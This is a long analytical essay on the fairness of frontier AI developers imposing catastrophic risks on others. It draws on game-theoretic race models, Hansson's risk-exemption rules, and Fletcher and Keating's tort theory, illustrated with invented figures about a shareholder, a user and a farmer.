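Competition makes the problem worse if being first is valuable. Testing takes time, and a company that releases first may win customers who find it hard to switch, or secure scarce chips and researchers. Each company may then skip precautions that it would take if the others did too. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of being first might be weak, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't find plausible.

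Since then, developers have described the same pressure themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons could affect its competitive position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which argues that the industry should not police itself, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its potential market is 30 trillion dollars. However, companies list nearly every conceivable danger when they sell shares, and they have an interest in believing that they can't slow down alone. These statements are evidence of pressure, but they don't prove that anyone has released a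 dangerous model because of it.

There is less experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that in a two-player race game, falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe over safe development. Most players came from South Africa and Poland and none ran an AI company, so the result may not apply to real developers. It does suggest that a developer who is behind may be more dangerous than one who is ahead.

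Other forces discourage this risk-taking. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. On paper, that duty covers people exposed to AI risks, but it doesn't specify how much weight their interests get. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" counteracts it. For example, he says recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice.

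Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, so some unilateral restraint is possible. Six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company near the front, and a company fighting for survival might not make that sacrifice.

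### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to show how two players could both rush to deploy a system even though each expects to lose by deploying it. The players are two identical states competing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system able to do all the intellectual work that people can. They care only about expected value. The model has five quantities:

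- V is the value of the system if it works safely.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe. This rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.
- D is the loss that each state suffers if the system is not safe.
- S is the share of V that goes to the state that comes second, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

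Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower saves the cost I but suffers the full catastrophe, because the ruin is global. The term (1 − π)D therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels when a state compares leading with following. If S is zero, leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A state in this range deploys although it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from letting its rival deploy.

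As an example with invented figures, suppose the system is worth 10 trillion dollars, costs 1 trillion and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and S is zero.

| Trillions of dollars | Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe | Each state loses 200 in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −2 | −12 |
| Payoff from letting the rival deploy | −10 | −20 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 8 | 8 |
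| Value at which a state prefers to lead | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Value at which the leader expects to gain | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| Value at which the two states together expect to gain | 23.3 | 45.6 |

Doubling the size of the catastrophe leaves the advantage of going first at 8 trillion. It also widens the suicide region, because the system must now be worth 23.3 trillion instead of 12.2 trillion before the leader can expect to gain. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state keeps the peace by not striking, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

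Tan's conclusion that higher risk doesn't deter the race is exactly right if the catastrophe would be larger, but not if it is more likely. A less safe system is also less likely to deliver the prize, so a lower chance of safety (π) means the prize must be worth more before a state prefers to lead. The effect is small. If π fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the required value would rise from 1.1 to 2 trillion.

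This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Tan points out that a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race is under way, reaches the opposite result. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

The same arithmetic shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a state is unsure whether its rival would deploy, and waiting costs nothing if the rival also waits. With a loss of 100 trillion, the state should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do so. That threshold rises to 60 per cent for a loss of 200 trillion and 92 per cent for 1,000 trillion. A bigger catastrophe therefore does deter the race, unless each side is nearly certain that the other will deploy.

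Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model competition between companies and also find that enough danger makes them careful. A careless company loses its own prize in a disaster, so the danger still affects its choice. But there is a "dilemma zone" where the companies would be better off if all of them were safe, yet each prefers to cut corners. With the model's payoffs, if cutting corners makes a company one and a half times as fast, this zone covers disaster risks from roughly 33 to 78 per cent. Those figures count only the companies' gains and losses, and including everyone else's would make safety worthwhile at a much lower risk.

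Mutual distrust makes Tan's race worse. Suppose a state believes that its own system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. In the example with a loss of 100 trillion, its expected loss from letting the rival deploy rises from 10 trillion to 20 trillion, so it would rather deploy a worthless system than wait. Both states may believe this about each other, though they can't both be right. Tan thinks Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have all justified their companies' speed this way. Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

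A limited disaster might not stop the race either, according to Tan. It would persuade both states that D is larger, and D cancels. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. Tan proposes three ways of doing that:

- **A deposit.** A state would pay a sum into an independent account before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that it would have to be 2D, or 200 trillion dollars in the example, and concedes that nobody could pay this. The equations, however, charge the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If a state forfeited it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's text proposes, 20 trillion would be enough. That is still beyond any company, but smaller deposits would narrow the suicide region.
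- **Sharing the prize.** If the follower received a large enough share, neither state would need to be first. In the example the share is about 48 per cent, and it approaches half as the catastrophe grows.
- **Verification.** A state that could see its rival was years from success could afford to test carefully. Near the end, the same information might set off a sprint, so Tan would combine verification with sharing the prize.

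These remedies are meant to protect the two racers from each other. Tan's benchmark for what is best for society counts only the racers' losses. Including one more country that has no AI programme but would also lose 100 trillion raises the value at which deployment is worthwhile from 23.3 to 34.4 trillion, even if that country gets a full share of the benefits. Sharing the prize between the racers would give that country nothing.

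### Would developers risk their own lives?

Some critics argue that extinction risk is not an externality, and that developers already have good reason to avoid it, because human extinction would kill founders and investors too. The argument came up in the debate around Sharpe's (2025) *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. On this view, companies that go ahead either think the danger is smaller than their opponents do or care more about the benefits. These critics say the problem is ignorance of what AI will do, and that research would help more than a tax.

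The objection is partly right. A founder who dies gets no benefit from 20 billion dollars, and the 1 trillion limit in the earlier illustration does not count the owners' lives. A developer that expected its next system to kill everyone would have no selfish reason to deploy it.

Each developer weighs the risk to their own life and not to the other eight billion. Suppose a founder worth 20 billion dollars would pay 100 million to reduce their own chance of death by 1 in 1,000. They would not pay 1 billion for a precaution that reduced the chance of human extinction by the same amount, even though it would save eight million lives on average, at 125 dollars each. Founders who cared about other people would pay more.

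AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the dangerous one. They value humanity's future highly, but not enough to sacrifice their career to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing that future. They are more tempted to deploy if they expect somebody else to deploy a similar model anyway. If five companies each added 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the total would be close to 10 per cent, but each company would weigh only its own 2 points against its profits.

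Some people who lead AI companies put high odds on disaster and carry on. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once gave the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". This does not settle whether developers take more risk because others share the losses, since someone can believe in a 10 per cent risk and still think that the benefits justify it, or that their own company makes the risk smaller.

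A better test, which the objection's own defenders proposed, is whether the companies lobby for everyone to slow down. If competition were forcing them to go faster than they wanted, they should be asking for a limit that also bound their rivals. They were not obviously doing so in 2025. In September 2026 Amodei called for coordinated slowing, and Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably. This counts against the objection, but not decisively, because Amodei's company was ahead at the time and a leader has less to lose from a slower race.

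The objection that developers would suffer from a catastrophe too is strongest for sudden extinction. Even there, it explains why a developer would refuse a large risk but not why it would spend enough to remove a small one. The objection is weaker if extinction would take decades, because today's owners could enjoy their wealth for most of their lives. It mostly fails for a pandemic or cyberattack that civilisation survived, because limited liability caps the owners' financial losses. If people permanently lost control to AI systems, the founders would lose it too. But if the companies kept control of the systems and everyone else lost their influence, the owners would gain that influence.

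## Is it enough that the exposed gain from the system as a whole?

Even a developer that counted every loss it might cause would still need a reason to be allowed to expose other people at all. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) holds that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, such as damage to their health or property, by other people's actions. Hansson calls the question of what can outweigh this right the exemption problem. A good enough reason overrides the right but doesn't cancel it, so people who justifiably expose others may still owe them something.

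Hansson tries out five rules, and changes the rule each time a case shows what is wrong with it.

### From total benefit to an equitable system

Rule 1 permits any risk whose benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them. It therefore permits the polluting factory in Sweden, however little the factory's neighbours gain.

Hansson's example of a gas leak shows that rule 1 can favor putting one person at very high risk. Gas is escaping in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one person can repair the leak. If the managers send the repairman in at once, there is a 0.9 chance that an explosion will kill him just after he finishes the job. If they release the gas into the air instead, he is safe, but each of 10,000 people nearby faces a 0.001 chance of death. Sending him in has 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas has 10, so rule 1 favors sending in the repairman. That choice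 would also very probably save lives. Hansson argues only that a rational decision-maker may refuse it because it is unfair to the repairman and infringes his rights, not that it is wrong.

The gas leak gives only limited support to an objection from people exposed to AI. It is troubling because one person would bear nearly all the danger, whereas the danger of human extinction would be spread about evenly, like the gas over the neighbourhood. An objection to frontier AI has to rest on who gains from it and how large the danger is, so the polluting factory is the closer comparison.

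The usual practical defence of rule 1 is that it works out well over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, then about 100 fewer people will in fact die each year. A single choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of one death offers no such assurance. Applying the same policy to more decisions lets larger disasters average out, but Hansson argues that nuclear war or an ecological threat to human life would not average out even if people made every decision this way. The same must be true of an AI catastrophe on that scale, so anyone who wants to weigh the total risk of one against the total benefit of AI needs a different defence.

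Rule 2 instead permits a risk only if the benefit to the person exposed outweighs the risk to them. A lone objector could again stop all driving in a town, because that person doesn't benefit from strangers' journeys. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the two rules the collectivist and individualist principles. It describes finding a principled compromise between them as a major challenge for the field, because the collectivist principle can override individuals' interests and the individualist one lets a minority block social progress.

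Rule 3, a first compromise, also permits a risk if it belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk and the person exposed gains more from the system than they risk. This allows driving, since each driver endangers the others and most people are better off with roads than without them. But it only lets people exchange risks of the same type. Suppose a factory near your home makes a product you never use and emits a chemical that slightly endangers your health. A distant factory makes something you do use and endangers its neighbours, one of whom uses the product made near you. You and that neighbour might both be better off with the two factories running, but rule 3 forbids them because the risks are different.

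Rule 4 permits any exposure that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Hansson's counterexample is a society with two classes of workers. The higher class leads a protected life, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Rule 4 permits this because even the lower class gains something.

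Rule 5 also requires the system to be equitable, which Hansson explains as a right to a fair share of its advantages. He calls this a preliminary proposal and accepts that it needs to be more specific.

### A shareholder, a user and a farmer

Suppose an AI catastrophe would be equally likely to kill a shareholder in an AI company, a chatbot user in a rich country, and a farmer in a country where few people are online.

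Frontier AI works to the shareholder's advantage unless the chance of catastrophe is high, so it passes rule 4. Rule 5 is harder to apply, even though the shareholder certainly gets at least a fair share. If "equitable" describes the whole system, a system that is unfair to the farmer cannot justify exposing anybody, including the shareholder. The wording of the rule suggests this reading, but Hansson's talk of a fair share suggests that only the exposed person's own share matters.

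The user gets a useful tool and may later get better medicine. If the chance of catastrophe is small, those benefits could be enough to satisfy rule 4. It is doubtful that they satisfy rule 5, because the user faces the same chance of death as a founder but gets a tiny fraction of the gain.

Whether rule 4 permits the farmer's exposure depends on what counts as the system, even though the farmer's life and danger are the same however it is described. If the system is the release of one new model, the farmer gains almost nothing from it and rule 4 forbids the exposure. If it is the development of AI over several decades, the farmer might gain from cheaper medicine and better crops, though nobody can promise that. If it is modern technology in general, which includes vaccines, fertiliser and mobile phones, the farmer almost certainly gains and rule 4 permits the exposure.

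The same difficulty arose when Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, applied Hansson's theory to preventive medicine. They looked at overdiagnosis, in which a diagnosis does a patient more harm than good, often because the condition would never have become serious. They concluded that a universal health care system is probably to everyone's advantage, but that this is much harder to show for a particular screening programme or a lower threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure. Under one guideline that lowered the threshold, about 80 per cent of newly diagnosed people got no extra protection against heart disease, and about 9 per cent benefited on balance.

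### Better off than what?

Whether the system works to someone's advantage also depends on what we compare it with. Hansson's society with two classes is compared with life outside society, and almost any system would be better than that. For frontier AI, it is more useful to compare the system with a world without frontier AI, with slower development, or with equally fast development that takes more precautions.

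The table illustrates this with invented units. On the present course, each person has an expected loss of 10, and the benefits are 100 for the shareholder, 25 for the user and 12 for the farmer. Slower development reduces the expected loss to 6 and the benefits to 60, 20 and 10. Safer development reduces the expected loss to 4 and the benefits to 80, 23 and 11.

| Net gain compared with no frontier AI | Present course | Slower AI | Safer AI |
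|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 90 | 54 | 76 |
| User | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| Farmer | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The present course is better for everyone than no frontier AI. Compared with slower AI, it is better for the shareholder, slightly better for the user and worse for the farmer. Compared with safer AI, it is better only for the shareholder. Different figures would give different results, and someone dying of a disease that AI might soon cure could lose a great deal from any delay.

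Safer AI is a realistic alternative, since the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lowered every risk estimate when they assumed cost-effective precautions. The researchers add that one model can contribute to many kinds of harm, so a measure such as filtering the model's inputs or protecting it from theft could reduce several risks at once.

If Hansson compared each system with the best alternative for the person exposed, every course in the table would fail for somebody. The farmer and the user do best with safer AI, and the shareholder does best on the present course. Someone could always complain that another arrangement would have suited them better.

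A more workable version of the theory would apply one baseline to everybody and use the requirement of equity to choose between the options that pass. With no frontier AI as the baseline, all three courses pass rule 4. Moving from the present course to safer AI then reduces the shareholder's gain from 90 to 76, while the user's gain rises by 4 and the farmer's net gain rises from 2 to 7. The total gain is larger on the present course, at 107 against 102, but a standard of fairness that gives enough extra weight to the people who gain least favours safer AI. The choice therefore depends on what "equitable" means.

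### What would make the system equitable?

Rule 5 could mean that everyone should gain equally, that people should gain in proportion to the danger they face, or that the worst off should gain more. Hansson doesn't choose between these. In the table, everyone's expected loss is the same, so gains in proportion to danger would also be equal gains, and the present course falls far short of both standards.

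In a later version, which Rogers and colleagues quote, Hansson asks for a "persistently justice-seeking social practice of risk-taking" instead of an equitable system. They say this is partly because nobody knows what a perfectly just distribution of risk would involve. The practice need only aim at justice, in particular by trying to limit the dangers to people who are already disadvantaged. The exposed person must also accept the practice in fact, by using its advantages. And they must have as much influence over their exposure as everyone who is similarly exposed can have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. This last condition rules out both a benevolent dictator who imposes fair risks and a system in which each person can veto everyone else's activities.

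It is easier to tell whether a practice aims at justice than whether it is just, but frontier AI would still have trouble meeting these conditions. Rogers and colleagues judged that a company selling genome tests is not seeking justice in Hansson's sense if it focuses on profits and what its customers want, with little concern for the risks to vulnerable people. AI companies can reply that they spend money on safety and, in Anthropic's case, have a legal duty to consider the public. Both count for something, but safety work that lowers everyone's risk equally does nothing in particular for the disadvantaged.

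The shareholder clearly meets the condition of acceptance. The user has accepted the practice in the sense that they use its products, but Rogers and colleagues doubt that use shows much if people don't understand the risk or have no alternative. Many women attend breast screening without knowing that it can lead to overdiagnosis, so their attendance doesn't show that they accept that danger. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has probably not thought about engineered pandemics, and giving up the chatbot would not make them any safer. The farmer has not used the advantages.

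Hansson's condition of equal influence is the furthest from being met. Anthropic's founders are as exposed to extinction as the farmer, but they control the company and the farmer has no say in it. The condition requires giving the farmer more influence, perhaps through a government with some power over which systems companies may build. It doesn't require eight billion people to vote on each new model, since that would probably destroy the benefits.

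Rogers and colleagues found this condition hard to use even for ordinary traffic, because citizens have few formal ways to influence traffic rules. A society could also meet it by giving everybody equally little say, which defeats its purpose. None of the three health practices they examined met all of Hansson's conditions, not even a well-run, publicly funded breast-screening programme that they considered fair in principle. Hansson says little about whether a practice must meet every condition, or whether meeting one to some degree is enough. If a good screening programme fails the test, the failure of frontier AI may show only that the test is too strict. The theory is more informative if practices can meet its conditions by degrees, since the screening programme comes much closer to meeting them than frontier AI does.

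### Can useful technologies make up for a dangerous one?

Hansson's rules apply to a system as a whole, so the benefits of one part can outweigh the risk of another. Suppose vaccines bring the farmer a benefit of 50 and an expected loss of 1, phones a benefit of 20 and a loss of 1, and frontier AI a benefit of only 2 and a loss of 10. The three together leave the farmer 60 better off, so the package passes rule 4. But the farmer would be 68 better off without frontier AI, and the benefits of vaccines and phones are no reason to accept it.

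One reply is Hansson's advice to weigh risks and benefits within a sector, such as health care or transport, because nobody could work out all the exchanges across a whole society. If AI is a sector, it has to justify its own risks, and here it fails to do so. But the boundaries of a sector are hard to draw, because companies sell the same model to hospitals, banks and armies, and a developer could present it as part of health care. Hansson notes that the way people group decisions can change what they decide. For example, protecting workers from radiation may get one priority when grouped with other radiation problems and a different one when grouped with other workplace problems.

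A better reply is to ask whether the good parts of the system need the dangerous part. Rogers and colleagues suggest something similar when they point out that health care would continue without a given screening programme, so patients may not have to accept overdiagnosis in order to have health care. By the same reasoning, the farmer can have vaccines without frontier AI. Developers could answer that some future medicines will depend on the very abilities that make a model dangerous. If so, those medicines should be counted as benefits of the dangerous abilities. Whether they will depend on those abilities is a factual question, and the answer depends on how much narrower or safer systems can do.

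Applying this test to each individual act would bring back the problem with rule 2. The roads would work just as well if one particular stranger stopped driving, so each of us could demand that each stranger stop. Hansson can avoid this by applying the test to general rules. A rule that let everyone veto every other driver would deprive everyone of the benefit of roads, but a rule that forbade companies to build one dangerous type of AI would leave the rest of modern technology in place.

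### A veto for people who gain nothing

Rule 5 may also forbid too much. An AI catastrophe could kill billions of people, including some who live so far from markets and hospitals that they will never gain anything from AI. Rule 5 seems to forbid exposing them to this danger, however small it is and however much everyone else benefits. If air travel is its own sector, the rule would also forbid flying planes over a hermit who never uses them.

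In an earlier talk on the myths of risk, Hansson wrote that only the individual's own interest should override the right, "barring exceptional cases", but he didn't explain what would be exceptional. Society could instead change the system so that it benefits the people it has left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an equitable system can be required to remove, or compensate for, inequalities that disease and disability cause. A similar requirement could cover people whom the benefits of a technology don't reach. The hermit would then have a claim on the people who gain rather than a veto, though this leaves open whether giving someone a share of the benefits makes it permissible to endanger them.

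Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, avoids the hermit's veto by giving rights to both sides. Everyone has a right that other people endanger them in relevant ways only for sufficient reasons, but everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. People may do some risky things without showing that each person exposed benefits, because a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much. They need sufficient reasons to impose other risks, because a general permission would do too much damage to people's well-being. Driving past the hermit's house is plausibly of the first kind. Frontier AI is of the second, because a ban would restrict the freedom of only a few companies and the possible harm is enormous.

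This gives the hermit weaker protection than Hansson does, since "sufficient reasons" might include benefits to other people. Steigleder limits this by holding that nobody may sacrifice one person for another, or even for many others. But the absolute right he considers here protects innocent people from others who intend to kill them. A developer whose system escapes its control has no such intention, so that right wouldn't apply.

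Hansson's version has another advantage for people exposed to a danger that nobody can measure. Because the justification is owed to the person exposed, a developer must give that person good grounds to think the system works to their advantage. An expert's reassurance may not be enough because, as Hansson points out, the possibility that the experts are wrong can be the largest part of the danger for a non-expert. In the table, the farmer's gain on the present course disappears if the expected loss rises from 10 to 12. Informed people disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that no developer can currently show the farmer whether their expected loss is below 12.

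## Does fairness require that the risks be mutual?

Hansson's test depends on what the exposed person gains from a system of risks. An earlier theory, from accident law, depends instead on the danger that person creates for others. On this view, people should put up with dangers they impose on one another about equally, such as those of ordinary traffic. Anyone who imposes a much greater danger owes something to the people who bear it.

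### Aircraft, ships and pets

Tort law determines when people must pay for injuries they cause. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, describes two ways judges can decide this. Under the "paradigm of reasonableness", they weigh a risk's benefits to society against its costs, and the victim gets nothing if the risk was worthwhile. Under the "paradigm of reciprocity", which Fletcher favours, they ignore the benefits to society and compare the risks the two parties impose on each other. The victim has a right to payment if the injury came from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from those the victim imposed in return.

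If an aircraft crashes into a house, the aircraft's owner has to pay even if the pilot flew carefully, because homeowners create no danger to aircraft. Lawyers call this strict liability. If two aircraft collide, a pilot pays only for careless flying, because each endangered the other just as much. Similarly, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the damage it does, but the owner of an ordinary pet is not. Most people have pets, children or friends who create some small risk to the neighbours, and these risks offset one another. Strict liability between people who endanger each other equally would only replace the risk of being injured with the risk of having to pay for someone else's injury.

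Fletcher's principle governs who pays for harm from one-sided risks and doesn't forbid the risks themselves. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept a ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, causing $500 in damage. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy but still made the shipowner pay. Fletcher accepts that society may often need some people to bear more risk than others. He holds that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, and that compensation substitutes for security that an activity takes away.

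### Why those who benefit should pay

The legal scholar Gregory Keating builds on Fletcher but points out that equal risks don't produce equal harms. Two careful drivers endanger each other equally, yet a crash may cripple one and leave the other unhurt, and serious crashes are too rare for the harms to even out over a lifetime. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (2000), Keating therefore argues that the people who gain from an activity should bear its accident costs, ideally in proportion to their gains, so that the costs don't fall on an unlucky few while everybody else benefits.

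American courts have often reasoned this way about organisations. In one case, a drunken sailor returning from shore leave flooded a dry dock, and the court held the Coast Guard responsible. The Coast Guard gained from giving its sailors leave, and drunken sailors were a predictable result. For defective products, *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) describes judges spreading the cost of accidents over the companies that profit from a product and the customers who use it. Under this approach, AI users would pay a share through higher prices, which is reasonable given how much some of them gain.

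Paying for harm doesn't give a company permission to cause as much as it likes. Keating argues in *Reasonableness and Risk* (2025) that a company must take reasonable care and also repair the harm that care didn't prevent.

### When payment comes too late

A shipowner who damages a dock can pay to rebuild it, but nobody can compensate a person who has been killed. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* concludes that tort law is incomplete for this reason and that governments must also regulate deadly risks directly. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, argues that when harm is irreparable, fairness must be secured before the harm occurs, which can require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would.

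Under the cost-benefit standard, a company should spend money on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected damage. American regulators sometimes use stricter standards. The feasibility standard requires companies to remove every significant risk they can without crippling the activity. Regulators applied it to cotton mills, where dust had given an estimated 35,000 current and former workers the most disabling grade of brown lung disease. The safety standard, which covers pesticide residues on food, requires companies to remove every significant risk, whatever benefits people lose. Both standards allow insignificant risks, because nearly everything people do carries a tiny chance of killing someone.

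Keating defends these standards by comparing what each person stands to lose. Suppose 10 million people who don't use an AI system each face a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will kill them, for about 10,000 expected deaths. A year's delay would remove the danger but cost a billion users 200 dollars' worth of convenience each. If officials value each death prevented at 10 million dollars, the delay would fail a cost-benefit analysis, because it would bring 100 billion dollars in benefits and cost 200 billion. On Keating's view, the companies should still delay, because no user would lose anything comparable to a life. If the delay also held up a medicine that would have saved 20,000 people, the losses on both sides would be comparable, and the number of people on each side would matter.

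Keating's argument doesn't fit an AI catastrophe perfectly. It concerns activities so large and long-lasting that they are certain to kill some people. An AI catastrophe may never happen, so a developer isn't knowingly trading certain deaths for profit. But a 1 per cent chance of human extinction would give every person a 1 per cent chance of death, which is hard to call insignificant. If the chance were one in a billion, the stricter standards might not apply. Keating's case for extra precaution therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, which experts dispute. Fletcher's comparison of who endangers whom depends on it less.

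The choice of standard also matters. The safety standard could require companies to stop developing frontier AI, but the feasibility standard never would, because it stops short of crippling an industry that thrives in the market. Keating doubts that market success should protect an industry in this way. Under apartheid, black South Africans accepted deadly work in the mines because they had no better choice, so the mines' success didn't show that the terms were fair. Keating thinks the safety standard suits pesticides because a society with plenty of food doesn't urgently need higher yields, while society depends on petroleum enough to justify the feasibility standard for refineries.

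The next, more powerful AI model seems more like the pesticide, because society doesn't yet depend on it and half of American users put little value even on today's chatbots. A patient whose disease the new model might help cure would reasonably disagree.

### Rivals and everyone else

Rival developers resemble aircraft sharing the same sky. If each is equally likely to lose control of a system, each endangers the other's owners and employees as much as its own. The same is true of the two states in Tan's model, because both suffer the same loss whichever one deploys an unsafe system. Fletcher allows that careless drivers may impose reciprocal risks on one another. By that reasoning, two equally reckless AI developers would have no claim against each other, but one that took much greater risks than its rival would owe the rival something.

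A country with no AI programme poses no comparable danger to the United States or China, and neither do most people who live in those two countries. A nurse in Ohio and a nurse in Shenzhen are both exposed to the risks of the AI race, but neither endangers the other by taking part in it.

Fletcher makes a similar point about cars. Drivers endanger one another, but motoring as a whole imposes a one-sided risk on pedestrians. When California's Supreme Court let bystanders sue the manufacturer of a defective car, it stressed that they could do little to protect themselves. Fletcher sees a driver as giving up some security in exchange for the freedom to drive. The pedestrian hasn't made that exchange, nor has the farmer who has never used AI made one with the developers. The danger two AI powers pose to each other is therefore no reason for a third country to accept danger from either.

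A government might reply that racing protects the third country, because a worse power would win if the government stopped. This could be true for some countries, but it is a claim about benefits, and the government would need evidence for it. The government would also have to compare the race with an agreement under which both rivals slowed down, which the third country might well prefer.

The rivals might instead say that they have no choice. Fletcher excuses people who act under compulsion, such as a New York cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, endangering a crowd of pedestrians. But the driver did nothing to create his emergency, whereas each AI rival helps create the pressure on the other. Fletcher also notes that people who use explosives or spray crops from the air rarely have such an excuse, because they usually choose the work and know its risks. Developers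 that warn their investors about catastrophe know the risks too. Even if the excuse worked, Fletcher thinks the victims would keep their right to compensation, which they couldn't enforce against whoever was excused but which might give them priority in a public insurance scheme.

Risks can also be mutual and still be excessive. Keating points out that drivers endanger one another equally whether the speed limit is 55 or 100 miles per hour, so reciprocity alone can't determine how much danger is acceptable. That also depends on whether the gains from driving fast are worth the threat to people's lives. Similarly, rival AI developers might all agree to test their systems for a week or for a year, and their risks would be mutual either way.

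One way to make a one-sided risk mutual is to let the victims impose the same risk. A New York court used this argument in 1873 when it refused to apply strict liability to a one-sided risk. The victim had to prove carelessness to recover damages, but was free to endanger others on the same terms. Keating objects that this invites people to "level up", which puts everyone in more danger. The equivalent for AI would be to tell countries outside the race that they may build frontier models too. Most have too little computing capacity to do so, and any that did would add to the danger for everyone, including themselves.

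### Can benefits replace the power to impose a like risk?

Keating thinks shared benefits can make up, at least in part, for risks that aren't mutual. Tanker lorries full of petrol can explode in a crowded street, and the right to operate one is worth little to most people because they will never want to. But nearly everyone gains from the petrol. Even residents of Manhattan, who drive less than most Americans, depend on it for taxis and deliveries. Keating considers it reasonable to allow the tankers if the people at risk are better off with them. The risk still isn't fully mutual, because many people benefit while only a few are burned. Keating therefore makes strict liability a condition of using the tankers.

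A chatbot user resembles the Manhattan resident. The farmer might too, if AI brings cheaper medicine and better crops. Keating adds that the benefits should normally arrive within the lifetime of the people who bear the risk, but a 70-year-old who is already exposed may not live to see them.

Keating holds that where a risk falls unequally, its terms should do as much as possible for the group that fares worst, so it isn't enough for the benefits to exceed the danger. This gives a definite meaning to "equitable", which Hansson left open. In the invented example of the shareholder, the user and the farmer, Keating's view would favour safer development, because the farmer gains the least of the three under every option and does better under safer development than under the others.

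After a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, nobody could pay or receive compensation. AI is therefore much harder to justify than the petrol tankers, even for people who gain from it, because its benefits and precautions would have to justify the danger without the payment that makes the tankers fair. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits, which suggests that a benefit must more than match the danger.

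Mutual danger also gives each party something to bargain with, while receiving benefits gives the farmer nothing of the kind. A driver who campaigns for a higher speed limit will have to share the road with faster cars, but a developer who takes more risk faces no new danger from the farmer and can stop providing the benefits at any time. Mutual danger doesn't always produce restraint, since Tan's two states race although each endangers the other.

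### How broadly should we describe a risk?

Fletcher admits that his test depends on which risks we group together. Someone playing baseball in the street and someone hunting quail in the woods seem to create different dangers. But if we describe both activities as sports that send objects through the air, the risks look alike, "whether the objects be baseballs, arrows, or bullets". Choosing the right description takes judgement, and Fletcher has no formula for it. Hansson faced a similar problem with the rule that let people exchange only risks of the same type.

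Whether the risks of AI are mutual depends on which risks we compare. If we compare only AI risks, countries without frontier AI impose none in return. If we compare all dangers to the whole world, those with nuclear weapons do impose some. If we compare the risks of modern technology in general, almost every country imposes some through its traffic, factories and laboratories.

Fletcher's principle also concerns the degree of a risk, so two risks aren't equal just because they fit the same broad description. A farmer's tractor and a system that could kill billions of people are both modern technology, but their dangers differ greatly in size. A government's weapons are also a poor reason to expose its citizens to risks from AI, since most of them have no control over those weapons. A nuclear-armed government may have a weaker complaint about AI than an unarmed neighbour, but a farmer in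 either country has the same complaint. Letting different catastrophic risks offset one another would allow each country to respond to an existing danger by creating a new one.

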